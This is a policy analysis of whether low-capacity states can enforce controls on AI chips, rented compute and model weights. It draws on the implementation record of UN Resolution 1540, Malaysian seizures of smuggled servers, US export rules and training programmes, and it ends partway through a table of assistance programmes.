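# Can Low-Capacity States Enforce Controls on AI Chips, Computing Power and Model Weights?

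## Resolution 1540, chip controls and what enforcement requires

An export control requires a government permit to send certain goods, software or technology out of a territory. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and the equipment for making them. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the most powerful AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models, mainly to keep those chips out of China. The chips travel inside servers as ordinary air cargo, pass through free trade zones, and go to resellers and data centres in countries that neither made the chips nor wrote the rules. The controls' success therefore depends partly on those countries' customs officers, licensing staff and prosecutors, few of whom needed to distinguish one server from another until recently.

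The nearest precedent is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. It obliges every state, including those with no licensing agency, to control goods useful for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This covers goods in transit to another country and goods in transshipment, meaning they change vehicle or vessel on the way. The resolution's 22-year record and a shorter record of chip smuggling cases are the best available evidence on whether low-capacity states can enforce controls on chips, rented computing power and the files that hold trained models.

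Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the same trade (mirror trade data) for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording origin and transit.

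### What the resolution demands

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace. *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls*, a chapter by the WTO secretariat, notes that the Charter obliges all UN members to comply with the Council's decisions. The resolution's operative text first bars states from supporting non-state actors who seek weapons of mass destruction, then requires states to pass and enforce laws against such attempts.

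Paragraph 3 is the part that calls for an administration. Under it every state must account for and secure sensitive items (3a), protect them physically (3b), and run border controls and law enforcement against trafficking and brokering (3c). Paragraph 3(d) adds export and transshipment controls, and it is unusually broad. It covers:

- laws on export, transit, transshipment and re-export, which means sending goods on to a third country after their export to a second;
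- controls on the funds and services behind such trade, with financing and transport as the named examples;
- controls on end users, the people or bodies who finally receive the goods;
- criminal or civil penalties, which states must enforce as well as enact.

Masahiko Asada, a professor at Doshisha University in Japan, credits the resolution with closing gaps left by older export control arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which have around forty members each, work by non-binding guidelines, and had largely left out transit and finance. But in *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, he finds three weaknesses. The Council set no deadline, so "technically" no state is ever in breach. It described the duties only as "appropriate" and "effective", which gives little help to an official who has never drafted an export control law. It also attached no control list, the schedule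 of items that need a permit.

The lack of a control list in the resolution matters most for a state that has no export controls yet. The resolution covers "related materials", which it defines by reference to multilateral treaties and arrangements or to national control lists. Asada points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention is the only weapons treaty with such a list, that membership of the arrangements is restricted, and that national lists exist only where a state already controls exports. Paragraph 6 only calls on states to develop lists "when necessary". Asada proposed that the Security Council make binding the lists it had already reproduced in UN documents for its North Korea sanctions.

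The claim about deadlines is debatable, since a duty with no grace period could just as well apply at once. In practice, the difference matters little. The Council created the 1540 Committee to follow implementation, and the committee keeps a table of each state's measures, but its *1540 Matrices* page states that the tables are not a tool for measuring compliance.

### One shipment, eight tasks

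On 15 October 2026, customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $400,000 each, in the free trade zone of Malaysia's main airport, outside Kuala Lumpur. The servers were declared as electric components and were in transit from one Asian country to another, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). In June, officers at the same airport had found 72 servers labelled "computer components", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Customs believes the same syndicate was behind both shipments.

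Malaysia caught these two cases, so they show enforcement mostly working. Another state, or Malaysia at another time, could fail at any of the tasks that enforcement requires.

Enforcement first requires a legal basis. Since 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin, but not every state has such a rule. Osborne (2023), in *Handbook of best practices for strategic trade control enforcement at ports*, notes that any duty to stop, inspect or seize controlled goods in transit depends on national law. Without such a law, an officer who opened the October crate might have had only a false declaration to act on. The state also needs a legal right to enter the zone and see the cargo data, which Osborne advises governments to write into their contracts with port operators.

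The state next needs a control list that describes chips precisely enough for an exporter to know whether a given model needs a permit. Most states add a catch-all control, which requires a permit for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. Osborne gives the example of heat-resistant paint ordered by a company with ties to missile manufacture. A catch-all is of little use unless the authorities keep a database of suspect buyers.

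Licensing happens before the goods reach the port. An officer reads the application, checks the buyer and whether the stated use makes sense, and grants or refuses the permit. Customs can then check the permit at the border. Smugglers do not apply for permits, so for a shipment like the October one, the licensing office helps mainly by giving customs a record of who holds one.

Someone then has to identify the goods. A customs officer sees a description, a value, a weight and a tariff code, but tariff codes sort goods by kind and don't show whether the processors inside are fast enough to need a permit. The World Customs Organization (WCO), which links national customs services, wrote a guide for this problem, with profiles of strategic goods arranged by chapter of the international tariff system.

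Inspecting cargo takes time. Osborne describes a standing conflict between enforcement and a port's throughput, and concludes that no current method can stop every violation. Officers therefore choose crates by risk. In 2016 Egyptian authorities searched the cargo ship *Jie Shun* and found North Korean weapons under iron ore. The bill of lading listed pump parts. Neither Fortune nor The Straits Times reports why Malaysian officers picked their crates. Knowing the reason would be useful because acting on a foreign tip takes far less capacity than running a risk-profiling system.

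Checking the end user is the hardest task for a transit state. An end-use check is an inspection to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient named in the paperwork. When goods are only passing through, the supposed recipient is in another jurisdiction, where the transit state's officers have no power to inspect. They can instead search company registers or ask a foreign counterpart for help.

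After a seizure, authorities have to investigate and prosecute. Malaysian customs called in the local firm that had facilitated the October shipment, and declined to name the chips' origin or destination while the case was open. Building a full case requires freight and bank records from several countries. If the case never reaches court, the smugglers lose little more than the cargo. Malaysian customs links this syndicate to five attempts, including the October one, which came four months after the June seizure.

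The allocation below roughly matches these tasks to the staff and information a state must have. It is inferred from how the tasks work, since the sources above contain no staffing standard for them.

| Task | Staff | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Legal drafters, a responsible ministry | Model laws, a map of free zones and their operators |
| Control list | Engineers who can read chip specifications | Current product data, other states' lists |
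| Licensing | Licensing officers with technical advice | Contracts, earlier refusals, watch lists |
| Identifying goods | Front-line officers, a specialist on call | Part numbers, photographs, tariff code guides |
| Inspecting cargo | Risk analysts, inspectors | Advance cargo data, shippers' histories |
| Checking end users | Analysts, contacts abroad | Company and ownership registers, site visits |
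| Investigating | Customs and financial investigators | Freight and bank records, foreign case files |
| Prosecuting | Prosecutors and judges who know trade law | A secure chain of evidence |

On this basis, a low-capacity state has few trained customs, licensing and investigative staff relative to the trade that crosses its territory. Such a state is not necessarily poor. A poor state with one quiet port may manage with a dozen good officers, while a rich state with a major air hub can have far too few.

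Customs services have described the shortage themselves in the WCO's *Strategic Trade Control Enforcement Project* (2023), whose text dates from 2014. It collects the difficulties that officials from more than 85 administrations raised at seminars, including resources, a legal basis with penalties that deter, exchange of information with intelligence and investigative agencies, training, and quick technical advice for front-line officers. Officials also worried about who is liable when an inspector makes a mistake and what to do with seized property, a serious question when the goods are $12 million of servers. The WCO judged that little can happen at working level until senior officials settle the questions of policy and money.

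### Chips, computing power and weights

The chain above assumes a box. AI controls deal with three different things, and only one of them comes in a box.

AI chips are physical goods, and US rules classify them largely by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. Compute is the computing power that the chips supply. A customer can rent it by remote access, using chips in a data centre abroad over a network without taking possession of them. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Sending the file abroad electronically is an intangible transfer, an export without a physical shipment.

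Enforcing controls on rented compute and model weights depends on licensing staff, investigators and the companies that keep customer records. There are no goods to identify or cargo to inspect, because nothing passes through customs, so a state that has spent its training budget on cargo inspectors could use few of them for this work.

### How US rules apply to goods abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives several ways an item outside the United States can fall under them. The regulations cover all items of US origin, wherever they are, and many foreign-made products with enough controlled US content. BIS's *What is a reexport?* puts the usual threshold for that content at 25 per cent of the product's value, and at 10 per cent for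 a few destinations.

US regulations reach AI chips mainly through the foreign direct product rule, because factories in Taiwan make many of the leading ones. The rule covers a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or the plant's major equipment, is such a product. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies to every destination.

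Under these regulations, a re-export is a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another. BIS treats goods that pass through a third country on the way as a re-export to the final destination, so a stop in Kuala Lumpur does not change the licence a shipper needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the statute behind the regulations covers foreign persons as well as Americans. BIS can impose civil penalties on violators and cut them off from US exports.

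The controls have changed repeatedly since 2022. In October of that year BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS closed that gap in 2023, partly by counting total processing performance and performance density, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with three tiers of countries, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. By then the US government had already required a licence for the H20. In August 2025 it approved sales of that chip to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, and in January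 2026 it opened case-by-case licensing for the stronger H200. Most recently, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including its classification for model weights, and added controls on remote access and on shipments to five countries.

### A duty on all states and a rule of one

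Enforcing controls on centrifuge parts involves the same eight tasks as enforcing controls on AI servers, so the record on one is evidence about the other. The laws behind the two sets of controls are very different.

Resolution 1540 binds every state, and its stated focus is non-state actors, meaning people or bodies that act without any state's lawful authority. Chatham House, the London policy institute, expected the resolution to have its major effect on them, provided that states carried it out. Paragraph 3 is broader. It requires controls against proliferation in general and does not mention non-state actors. Even so, the resolution concerns weapons that nearly every government agrees should not spread.

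Chip controls are mostly US rules aimed chiefly at China. Their targets include ordinary Chinese companies, some with close trading ties to the states through which the chips pass. The US regulations place duties on exporters, re-exporters and others who handle the goods, and their provisions on scope do not require foreign governments to inspect or seize anything. Third states therefore appear to have no general duty to enforce the controls, though a state can take on that duty through its own law, as Malaysia did under US pressure.

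One could try to bring chips under Resolution 1540. Its "related materials" include items on national control lists that could be used for weapons design, and BIS argues that advanced AI could help develop more effective weapons of mass destruction. But the resolution leaves each state to choose its own list, so the governments whose cooperation is in doubt would have no obligation to control chips under this argument if they never listed them.

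The United States has leverage over other governments in place of a legal duty on them to enforce chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that "tolerate evasion". Leverage can persuade a government to pass a law, but American officials still cannot police a foreign airport alone. The regulations allow them to investigate and verify shipments abroad, with due care and as far as possible in line with the host country's laws. In practice, an official in Washington who learns of servers in a foreign free zone will have to ask local customs officers to open the crate, and those officers will need a local law to hold the servers.

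## How states carried out Resolution 1540, 2004 to 2026

The main evidence on how far states have carried out the resolution is a set of matrices, one for each UN member, that the 1540 Committee has kept since 2005. The matrices cover statutes in detail but contain very little about how officials apply them.

### How the Committee fills in a matrix

The 1540 Committee's experts draft each matrix, mostly from reports that governments submit. The Committee explains that the draft then goes to the government concerned for comment, and that the final version is published only with that government's consent.

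Governments had submitted 430 reports by April 2016, but 331 of those arrived between 2004 and 2008, and 63 states had sent only one. The experts have therefore relied more and more on official documents from public sources, according to the 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016).

The template for the 2016 matrices had 332 fields per state. Judging by the review's totals, 78 of them covered the bans in paragraph 2 of the resolution, which forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use the weapons. Another 98 covered accounting for and protecting sensitive materials, and 156 covered border and export controls.

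An "X" in a field means the Committee has found a relevant measure, such as a section of a penal code. A question mark means the law on record may be incomplete or irrelevant. "NA" means the state has declared in a binding instrument that it holds no relevant materials or facilities. A blank means the Committee lacks the information to enter an X or a question mark.

The Committee warns that an X does not show that the state has fully met the obligation. For example, a forty-year-old customs act that lets officers search any cargo could plausibly earn a state an X for border controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials, even if the act mentions none of them. A blank doesn't show a breach either, because the state may have a law it didn't report.

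The matrix has separate columns for legal framework and enforcement, but a penalty clause is enough to count as enforcement. For export controls on missiles and other means of delivery, the review's text counts 63, 67 and 64 states with civil or criminal penalties in the nuclear, chemical and biological fields. An annex lists the same three numbers as "enforcement measures". A state that has never inspected a shipment can therefore have an X in both columns. Even by this broad definition, enforcement lags behind law. In a background paper for the review, the 1540 Committee (2016) reported that the increase in nuclear control measures since 2011 came mostly from legal frameworks, without a matching rise in enforcement measures.

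Comparisons over time also need care. Some measures that appeared as new in 2016 came from laws passed before 2010 that the earlier matrices had missed. Other measures disappeared between the two editions. The Committee attributes a fall in biological security measures to a stricter reading of the laws, so a state's score can drop without any change in the state.

### The figures

The Committee has carried out three comprehensive reviews, in 2009, 2016 and 2022. In 2016 it found 30,632 measures out of a possible 64,076, or 48 per cent. The average state had 159 of a possible 332, up from 134 in 2011 and 93 in 2008. If the average kept rising by 25 measures every five years, it would take about 35 years from 2016 to reach 332, although some fields will never apply to some states.

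The table shows how many states had a legal measure on record for each type of control. Where the 1540 Committee counts each weapon category separately, the figures are for nuclear-related materials. The percentages are out of 192 UN members for 2011 and 193 for 2016.

| Control | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Border controls | 163 (85%) | 178 (92%) |
| Export control law | 116 (60%) | 137 (71%) |
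| Export licensing | 90 (47%) | 114 (59%) |
| Financing of illicit trade | 33 (17%) | 109 (56%) |
| Control list | 79 (41%) | 94 (49%) |
| End-user controls | 71 (37%) | 77 (40%) |
| Brokering controls | 74 (39%) | 65 (34%) |
| Catch-all controls | 59 (31%) | 60 (31%) |

Nearly all states have border controls, up from 59 per cent in 2008, but fewer have more specialised controls. At least 43 states had an export control law for nuclear items but no list of those items, and at least 60 had such a law but no end-user controls. Controls on transport services, which would apply to freight firms, were rarer still, existing in at most 41 states. Biological controls are mostly less common than nuclear ones, and the number of states with a biological export control law fell from 113 to 103.

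The table has no row for transit, transshipment and re-export because the Committee discusses them as part of export control and gives no separate totals. They are the most important duties for a trading hub. A state without an export control law is unlikely to have a working permit system for transit, so probably no more than 71 per cent of states have one.

The review also counts states whose border authorities have technical support: 99 for nuclear materials, 79 for chemical and 75 for biological. Most of this support is detection equipment, mainly radiation scanners, and a UN customs data system that many countries use to process cargo declarations. The scanners do not help find AI servers, but the data system could help officers choose which crates to open if they know what to look for.

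Regional differences are larger than the changes over time. This table gives the share of all possible measures that the Committee had on record in 2016, by UN regional group.

| Region | All measures | Bans on non-state actors | Accounting for and protecting materials | Border and export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 28% | 48% | 27% | 18% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 39% | 74% | 37% | 26% |
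| Asia-Pacific | 41% | 61% | 33% | 36% |
| Eastern Europe | 80% | 89% | 68% | 82% |
| Western Europe and others | 85% | 89% | 72% | 90% |

Western states have in place about the same share of the possible export and border controls as of the possible bans. In Africa the share drops from 48 per cent for bans to 18 per cent for controls, and in Latin America from 74 to 26. Wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. The Asia-Pacific group, which includes Japan, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies, scores less than half as high as Eastern Europe on export and border controls, though its many small island states pull the average down. Many Eastern European states belong to the European Union, which gives its members a common export control regulation and list, so they did not have to write their own.

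### Which obligations lag

Earlier treaties had already imposed many of the obligations that are most widely covered by national laws. By 2016, 179 states had laws to account for the production of nuclear materials, mostly because of their safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Only 97 had laws to secure that production.

Chemical weapons offer a closer comparison because the treaty and the resolution overlap only in part. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to ban manufacture but, unlike the resolution, does not separately require a ban on transport. The 1540 Committee found that 161 states banned manufacture by non-state actors and 106 banned transport. At least 55 states had therefore banned the manufacture of chemical weapons but not their transport.

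Neither the nuclear treaties nor the counter-terrorism conventions contain a rule on nuclear means of delivery. The number of states that forbid non-state actors to have such means rose from 40 in 2011 to 41 in 2016.

Similarly, brokering controls lag because each state decides what brokering means, though the resolution requires all states to combat illicit brokering. The Committee does not explain the apparent fall from 74 to 65 states with these controls, which may reflect a stricter reading of old laws rather than repeals.

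This is discouraging for AI chips because no treaty covers them, so legislatures have no treaty law to build on as they do for chemical weapons. A legislature can copy the control list of the US or another state, but only if it has the political will.

### Financing and its outside reviewers

Resolution 1540 contains two financing duties. Paragraph 3(d) requires controls on trade finance, and paragraph 2 requires states to forbid the financing of weapons activities by non-state actors. *Resolution 1540 (2004) and Proliferation Finance*, by Brewer, a former coordinator of the Committee's group of experts, compares the results of the 2016 and 2022 reviews.

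The Committee found that 88 per cent of all possible measures to implement the ban were in place in 2022, up five points from 2016. About 58 per cent of states had relevant measures on trade controls, which was not significantly different from the 2016 share. Brewer calls 58 per cent rather low for a duty that dates from 2004.

Even the 58 per cent figure overstates how well states have complied. The laws behind it deal mainly with terrorist financing and money laundering, or set up financial intelligence units, the offices that collect banks' reports of suspicious payments. The 1540 Committee notes, in discussing the paragraph 2 bans, that counter-terrorism instruments generally require proof of terrorist intent, which Resolution 1540 does not. A freight agent who finances a shipment of centrifuge parts purely for profit could fall outside such a law while the state keeps its X. The same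 gap would matter for chip controls, because most chip smuggling is presumably for profit too.

The increase from 33 states to 109 between 2011 and 2016 probably has the same explanation. The experts likely gave credit for money-laundering laws that states had passed for other reasons, since 76 governments are unlikely to have written trade-finance controls in five years.

Controls on financing are, in principle, subject to outside review. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has countries review one another and publishes the results. According to Brewer, states work hard before a review to have laws in place and enforce them. The 1540 Committee has no comparable tool. States can hold voluntary peer reviews under the resolution, but only seven had taken place worldwide by early 2023, according to the Committee's *Briefing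 to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023).

According to Brewer, the FATF's requirements on proliferation cover only the Security Council's targeted sanctions on North Korea and leave out both financing duties of Resolution 1540. A state can therefore earn a good FATF rating on proliferation financing by freezing the assets of named North Koreans, even if it has no controls on who pays for suspicious transshipments. Brewer wants the FATF to add the 1540 duties to its standards, or at least to publish guidance on them.

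### Capacity or will

One explanation for the gaps is that states lack legal drafters, engineers and trained officers. A competing explanation is that governments have the means but see no reason to act. Model laws and training should help in the first case, but training will achieve little in the second.

The regional table seems to support lack of capacity as the explanation. A ban takes one vote in parliament, while export control takes a licensing office, a list that someone keeps up to date and officers who understand it. African states have far fewer export control measures than bans. Asada's complaint that the duties are too vague for newcomers also suggests a lack of capacity. Governments have more or less confirmed this, as Iraq, Cabo Verde and Guyana were among those that asked the Committee for help with control lists.

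A government that didn't care about proliferation would also pass the cheap law, report it to the UN's 1540 Committee and skip the more expensive office needed to enforce controls. The gap between bans and controls therefore doesn't show whether states lack capacity or will.

Brewer leans towards unwillingness as the explanation, at least on financing. He thinks the lack of progress between 2016 and 2022 suggests that states give trade-finance controls a low priority. The counter-terrorism laws strengthen his case, because they show that many governments could write financial rules and set up offices to apply them when they faced public reviews. But those governments had detailed FATF standards to follow. Brewer himself describes trade-finance controls as complex to formulate and notes that the Committee has offered no direction on them. Some of the apparent indifference may therefore be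 due to a lack of instructions.

In Africa, the share of measures on record rose by ten points between 2011 and 2016. The 1540 Committee observes that this coincided with its closer work with African governments and the African Union, whose 2013 summit had called for better implementation. More generally, states that started with low scores gained about 12 points on average, compared with about 4 for high scorers, which had less room to rise. Outside help may have caused the gains, but so may the political decision at the summit or more complete reporting. A visit from the Committee often leads to a new national report, which can change a blank entry to an X.

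Not all the governments that had sent no report by April 2016 lacked the capacity to write one. Somalia, the Central African Republic and Haiti had more urgent problems, but North Korea had enough staff to prepare a report.

A third cause, which deserves more attention, is that some states have little nuclear industry to regulate. The Committee found that members of regional groups that use less nuclear energy have fewer controls on nuclear materials. One group had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had four. A state with no reactor can reasonably put off writing rules about reactor fuel, but not rules about transit, because smugglers can route goods through a country that makes nothing. The Committee notes that a state's role in global supply chains, for example through free trade zones, does not necessarily match its industrial capabilities.

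Capacity and will probably matter at different stages. Passing a law takes political will and a few competent drafters, whom a government can borrow. Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips, introduced under US pressure, shows that a strong enough incentive can produce a law quickly. Enforcing a law at the airport takes trained staff, whom no government can recruit quickly, so even a willing government could miss most illegal shipments. The matrices measure only the first stage, so they mainly help explain why states pass laws, not how well they enforce them.

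### The objection to Council legislation

Resolution 1540 binds every state, unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. The fifteen members of the Security Council adopted the resolution, and other states' parliaments had no part in the decision. Critics object that the Council acted as a legislature and imposed duties to address a danger that was a low priority for many of the states that had to carry them out.

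Some of those states' requests for help show what they ranked higher. Through the Committee, Grenada sought help with disposing of obsolete pesticides, among other things, and Malawi asked for better surveillance of infectious diseases. Both projects have some connection with chemical and biological security, but they would have been worth doing without the resolution.

Asada gives the best reason for having used the Security Council. The older export control arrangements kept their membership small to avoid sharing sensitive information with risky states, which left out countries with important transit ports. Opening the arrangements to everyone would have defeated their purpose. A Council resolution could bind the excluded countries without giving their governments the information. The vote was also unanimous, though this is evidence of support only among the Council's fifteen members.

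It is hard to establish how far the objection has reduced compliance. It hasn't led to a boycott, since the number of states that had reported at least once rose from 176 in April 2016 to 185 in 2022, according to the 1540 Committee. But reporting is the easiest form of compliance. Better evidence is the gap in compliance between obligations that states had accepted by treaty and those that came only from the Council, such as the ban on transporting chemical weapons. States may work harder at rules they agreed to, but treaties also come with secretariats that help to draft the laws, which would produce the same gap even if no state resented the Council.

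The 2016 review discussed a partial remedy, which it called differentiation. All states would have the same duties, but the Committee could consider a state's ability to make and export sensitive goods when judging its export controls. This is sensible for a small agricultural country. Applied carelessly, however, it would make the Committee most lenient with a state that manufactures nothing but has a busy free trade zone, where smugglers would most want weak controls.

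### The Committee since 2022

The Committee has a long-term mandate but too few people. Its previous ten-year mandate ran until April 2021, but the review due before then finished only in 2022, after the pandemic had disrupted meetings. The Council extended the mandate for short periods and then, in Resolution 2663, renewed it until 30 November 2032.

The members disagreed about what the renewed Committee should do, as they had in the previous review. In 2016 a proposal to merge the Committee's expert group with staff of the UN disarmament office found little support, and the recommendations were fairly general, according to *Open Debate and Adoption of Resolution on the 1540 Comprehensive Review* (2016) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

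In February 2022 Russia, then president of the Council, argued that the future mandate should rest only on elements of earlier resolutions that had proved useful. China asked for equal attention to the legitimate concerns of all parties (UN Security Council, 2022). After the November vote, the US representative complained that one Council member had blocked efforts to change the Committee's work, according to the trade journal WorldECR (2022), which did not name the member. Brewer writes that some Committee members also proposed stronger language on financing during the review but did not get it.

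More recently, the group of experts that drafts the matrices has been short of members. It should have nine, but in March 2026 it had six, and the Committee was still considering the other three posts, according to Security Council Report (2026). The UN Secretary-General had appointed a new coordinator, Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil, in January.

The Committee also had no chair, because Council members could not agree on who would lead the subsidiary bodies in 2026. The United States, which held the Council presidency in March, gave the annual briefing on the 16th in the chair's place. The posts were still empty when Security Council Report published its *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*, which describes significant strain on the subsidiary bodies' work.

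The Committee has nevertheless produced a guide that could help low-capacity states whose drafters have no control list or model law. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider writing a technical reference guide to the resolution. According to *1540er* (2026), the newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the first such guide, a voluntary one on national export controls, came out in time for the March 2026 briefing, more than fourteen years after the Council's request.

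The next comprehensive review is due in December 2027. Many Council members told the March meeting that the vacancies had to be filled and the chairs appointed in good time for it. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (2026) adds that the review should direct support to the states that need it most. That would require experts to identify those states. The dispute over the 2026 chairs may also delay the talks on who will chair the Committee in 2027.

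## Assistance requests, matchmaking and training programmes

Resolution 1540 addresses weak capacity through foreign help. Paragraph 7 recognises that some states will need assistance and invites others to offer it in response to specific requests. The 1540 Committee matches states that request help with providers, which it calls matchmaking. It has no trainers or aid budget, so it can do little more than introduce a government to a provider. Much of the training for customs and licensing officers comes from US, EU and WCO programmes that deal with governments directly.

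### From request to delivery

A government first decides what kind of help it wants. The Committee's experts can help draft a national report, an action plan or the request itself, according to a guide by UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. For anything larger, such as new legislation, licensing software, detection equipment or training in how to identify goods, the government needs an outside provider.

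The government then fills in a voluntary template, stating what help it wants, which paragraph of the resolution the request serves, and what related help it has already received. Its mission in New York sends the template to the Committee's chair with a formal diplomatic note. A government can also include the request in a national report or action plan.

The 1540 Committee posts offers of help on its website and sends each request to the bodies that made those offers. Its *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* calls this a "clearing house". A willing provider still has to agree the details with the requesting government, find the money and deliver the help. The Committee's experts report to it periodically on the status of requests, and did so three times in 2024.

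Providers have their own form, the 1540 Committee's *Voluntary assistance offer template* (2024), a grid on which they tick outreach, drafting, training, equipment or funding for each duty and each type of weapon. Ten rows deal with border and export controls, including licensing, control lists, end-user checks and electronic transfers of technology. No row is specific to transit, so a provider that could help a trading hub with transit permits would have to say so in the comments. The form's list of typical funding offers includes outreach and equipment but not salaries.

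Assistance can take more than two years to arrive, as Tajikistan's case shows. In 2021 Tajik authorities seized 133 pieces of uranium dioxide, weighing 607 grams, from citizens who allegedly planned to sell them at home or in Afghanistan. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism received a request from Tajikistan through the 1540 Committee in August 2022, as the office's staff recount in UNICRI's *Domestic Controls* (2024). A year later Tajikistan made a second official request, this time to an EU-funded facility run by the office. UN officials visited the capital in October 2023 and found that the reopening of five border crossings with Afghanistan was a significant challenge. In October 2024 the office delivered 30 personal radiation detectors and one four-wheel-drive vehicle, and trained 28 border guards for two days.

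That took 26 months. The Committee doesn't seem to have caused the delay, since the request had reached a provider by the first month. Most of the time apparently went on finding a funder and designing the package. A similar wait would be a serious problem for AI chips, because BIS introduced its chip controls and then rewrote them within the same 26 months.

### Where requests stall

Most states never request assistance. In June 2025 the 1540 Committee had records of 33 matchmaking requests from 24 states, and 11 states had asked it directly for help with reports or action plans. In 2016, 99 states had no control list for nuclear-related goods. Some of them have probably written one since, and others may have little need for one, but clearly far more states have gaps than ask for help.

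New requests also arrive slowly. The Committee received four matchmaking requests in 2024 and none in the first seven months of 2025. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) reports five new requests in 2025 by 19 November, though this count may include requests for direct help. UNICRI's overview from June 2024 gives 14 requests from Africa, eight from Asia and the Pacific, and seven from Latin America and the Caribbean. This is about one request for every four states in Africa and one for every five in Latin America and the Caribbean.

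Requests are few partly because making one takes capacity that these states lack. The form requires a detailed description of the help needed, which is hard to write for a government that has never run a licensing office. The Committee's experts will help to fill it in, but their group is short of members. A less worrying reason is that governments can go straight to a provider. The EU's programme alone has offered help to 53 countries, more than twice as many as have made a matchmaking request.

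Finlay (2014), in *Southern Flows*, a book by the Stimson Center and the Stanley Foundation, found that donors often could not act on requests for assistance because they were too vague. He also found that most requests were for money, while most offers were for technical help. For example, a government that needs money to pay inspectors may only be offered training for them.

The list of offers is also dated. In 2024 the Committee invited every UN member and 39 organisations to update what they offered, but by August 2025 only two states and one international organisation had done so. The Committee lists 46 states and 20 organisations as providers, or two for every matchmaking request, but a government can't tell from the list whether a provider still has the money or the trainers.

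The Committee also causes delays. Its experts' proposals go through a no-objection procedure, which lets a single member stop them. During the 2022 review the United States argued that no other subsidiary body of the Council worked under such "self-defeating constraints", according to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Russia wants the experts to act only under the Committee's strict direction, and warned in 2024 against using the Committee's work as a pretext for interference in states' internal affairs. The worry has some basis, because an expert who helps a government fix its border controls also learns where they are weak. But the procedure lets even members with no stake in a project hold it up.

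Vacant posts need not stop the Committee from planning its work. According to Security Council Report, when the Council could not agree on chairs for 2026, the United Kingdom, as the Committee's vice-chair, drew up a list of activities for the year, and the members adopted it.

### What the evaluations found

In *Match or Mismatch?*, Cupitt and Vecellio (2019) of the Stimson Center compared formal requests for border and export control assistance, taken from the Committee's website, with projects in the Assistance Support Initiative, Stimson's own database of assistance. They found that no existing data collection gave a full picture of the assistance process, so donors could not easily tell who else had already trained a given customs service.

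Even with perfect data, the method could only measure how well offers match the needs of governments that asked for help, which are a small and probably unrepresentative group.

The mismatch remained two years later. A July 2021 policy paper, summarised on the Stimson Center's *All Project Content* page, found that formal requests were going unmatched while providers offered hundreds of activities around the world. A separate Stimson Center memo reported that both sides were considerably dissatisfied and had no single forum where they could meet and no central list of offers. The Committee's own list contains only what providers have formally notified to it.

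Requests go unanswered despite the many assistance activities, probably because providers mostly run programmes they designed in advance, with partners they chose themselves. A country that asked for a laboratory may be offered a place for an official at a regional workshop on licensing, which doesn't meet its request.

*Lessons on Successful Assistance Matchmaking for Weapons Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), a master's project at the University of Minnesota, attributes the Committee's difficulty in setting up partnerships to the volume and variety of requests. Variety is the more plausible cause, because the Committee has had to find providers for radiation detection, pesticide disposal, disease surveillance and control lists, and few organisations work on more than one of these. Volume is not a convincing cause, since only 33 requests are on record after two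 decades.

The same complaints have lasted for at least a decade. Gahlaut (2024), in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation*, reports frustration among all participants in the process and doubts about whether its results can last. In November 2024 the Committee revised its 2018 procedures to share requests and process responses faster, but the changes do not address the gap between what governments request and what donors will fund.

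### The programmes outside the Committee

Three programmes provide much of the practical training in trade controls. They choose their partners and activities without waiting for a request to come through the UN, though they sometimes work with it.

| Programme | Who runs it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) | US State Department | Help with laws, control lists and enforcement, including work with port officials |
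| Partner-to-Partner (EU P2P) | European Union | Legal workshops, online courses, table-top exercises and training for trainers |
| Strategic Trade Control Enforcement | WCO | Customs training, an implementation guide and joint operations |

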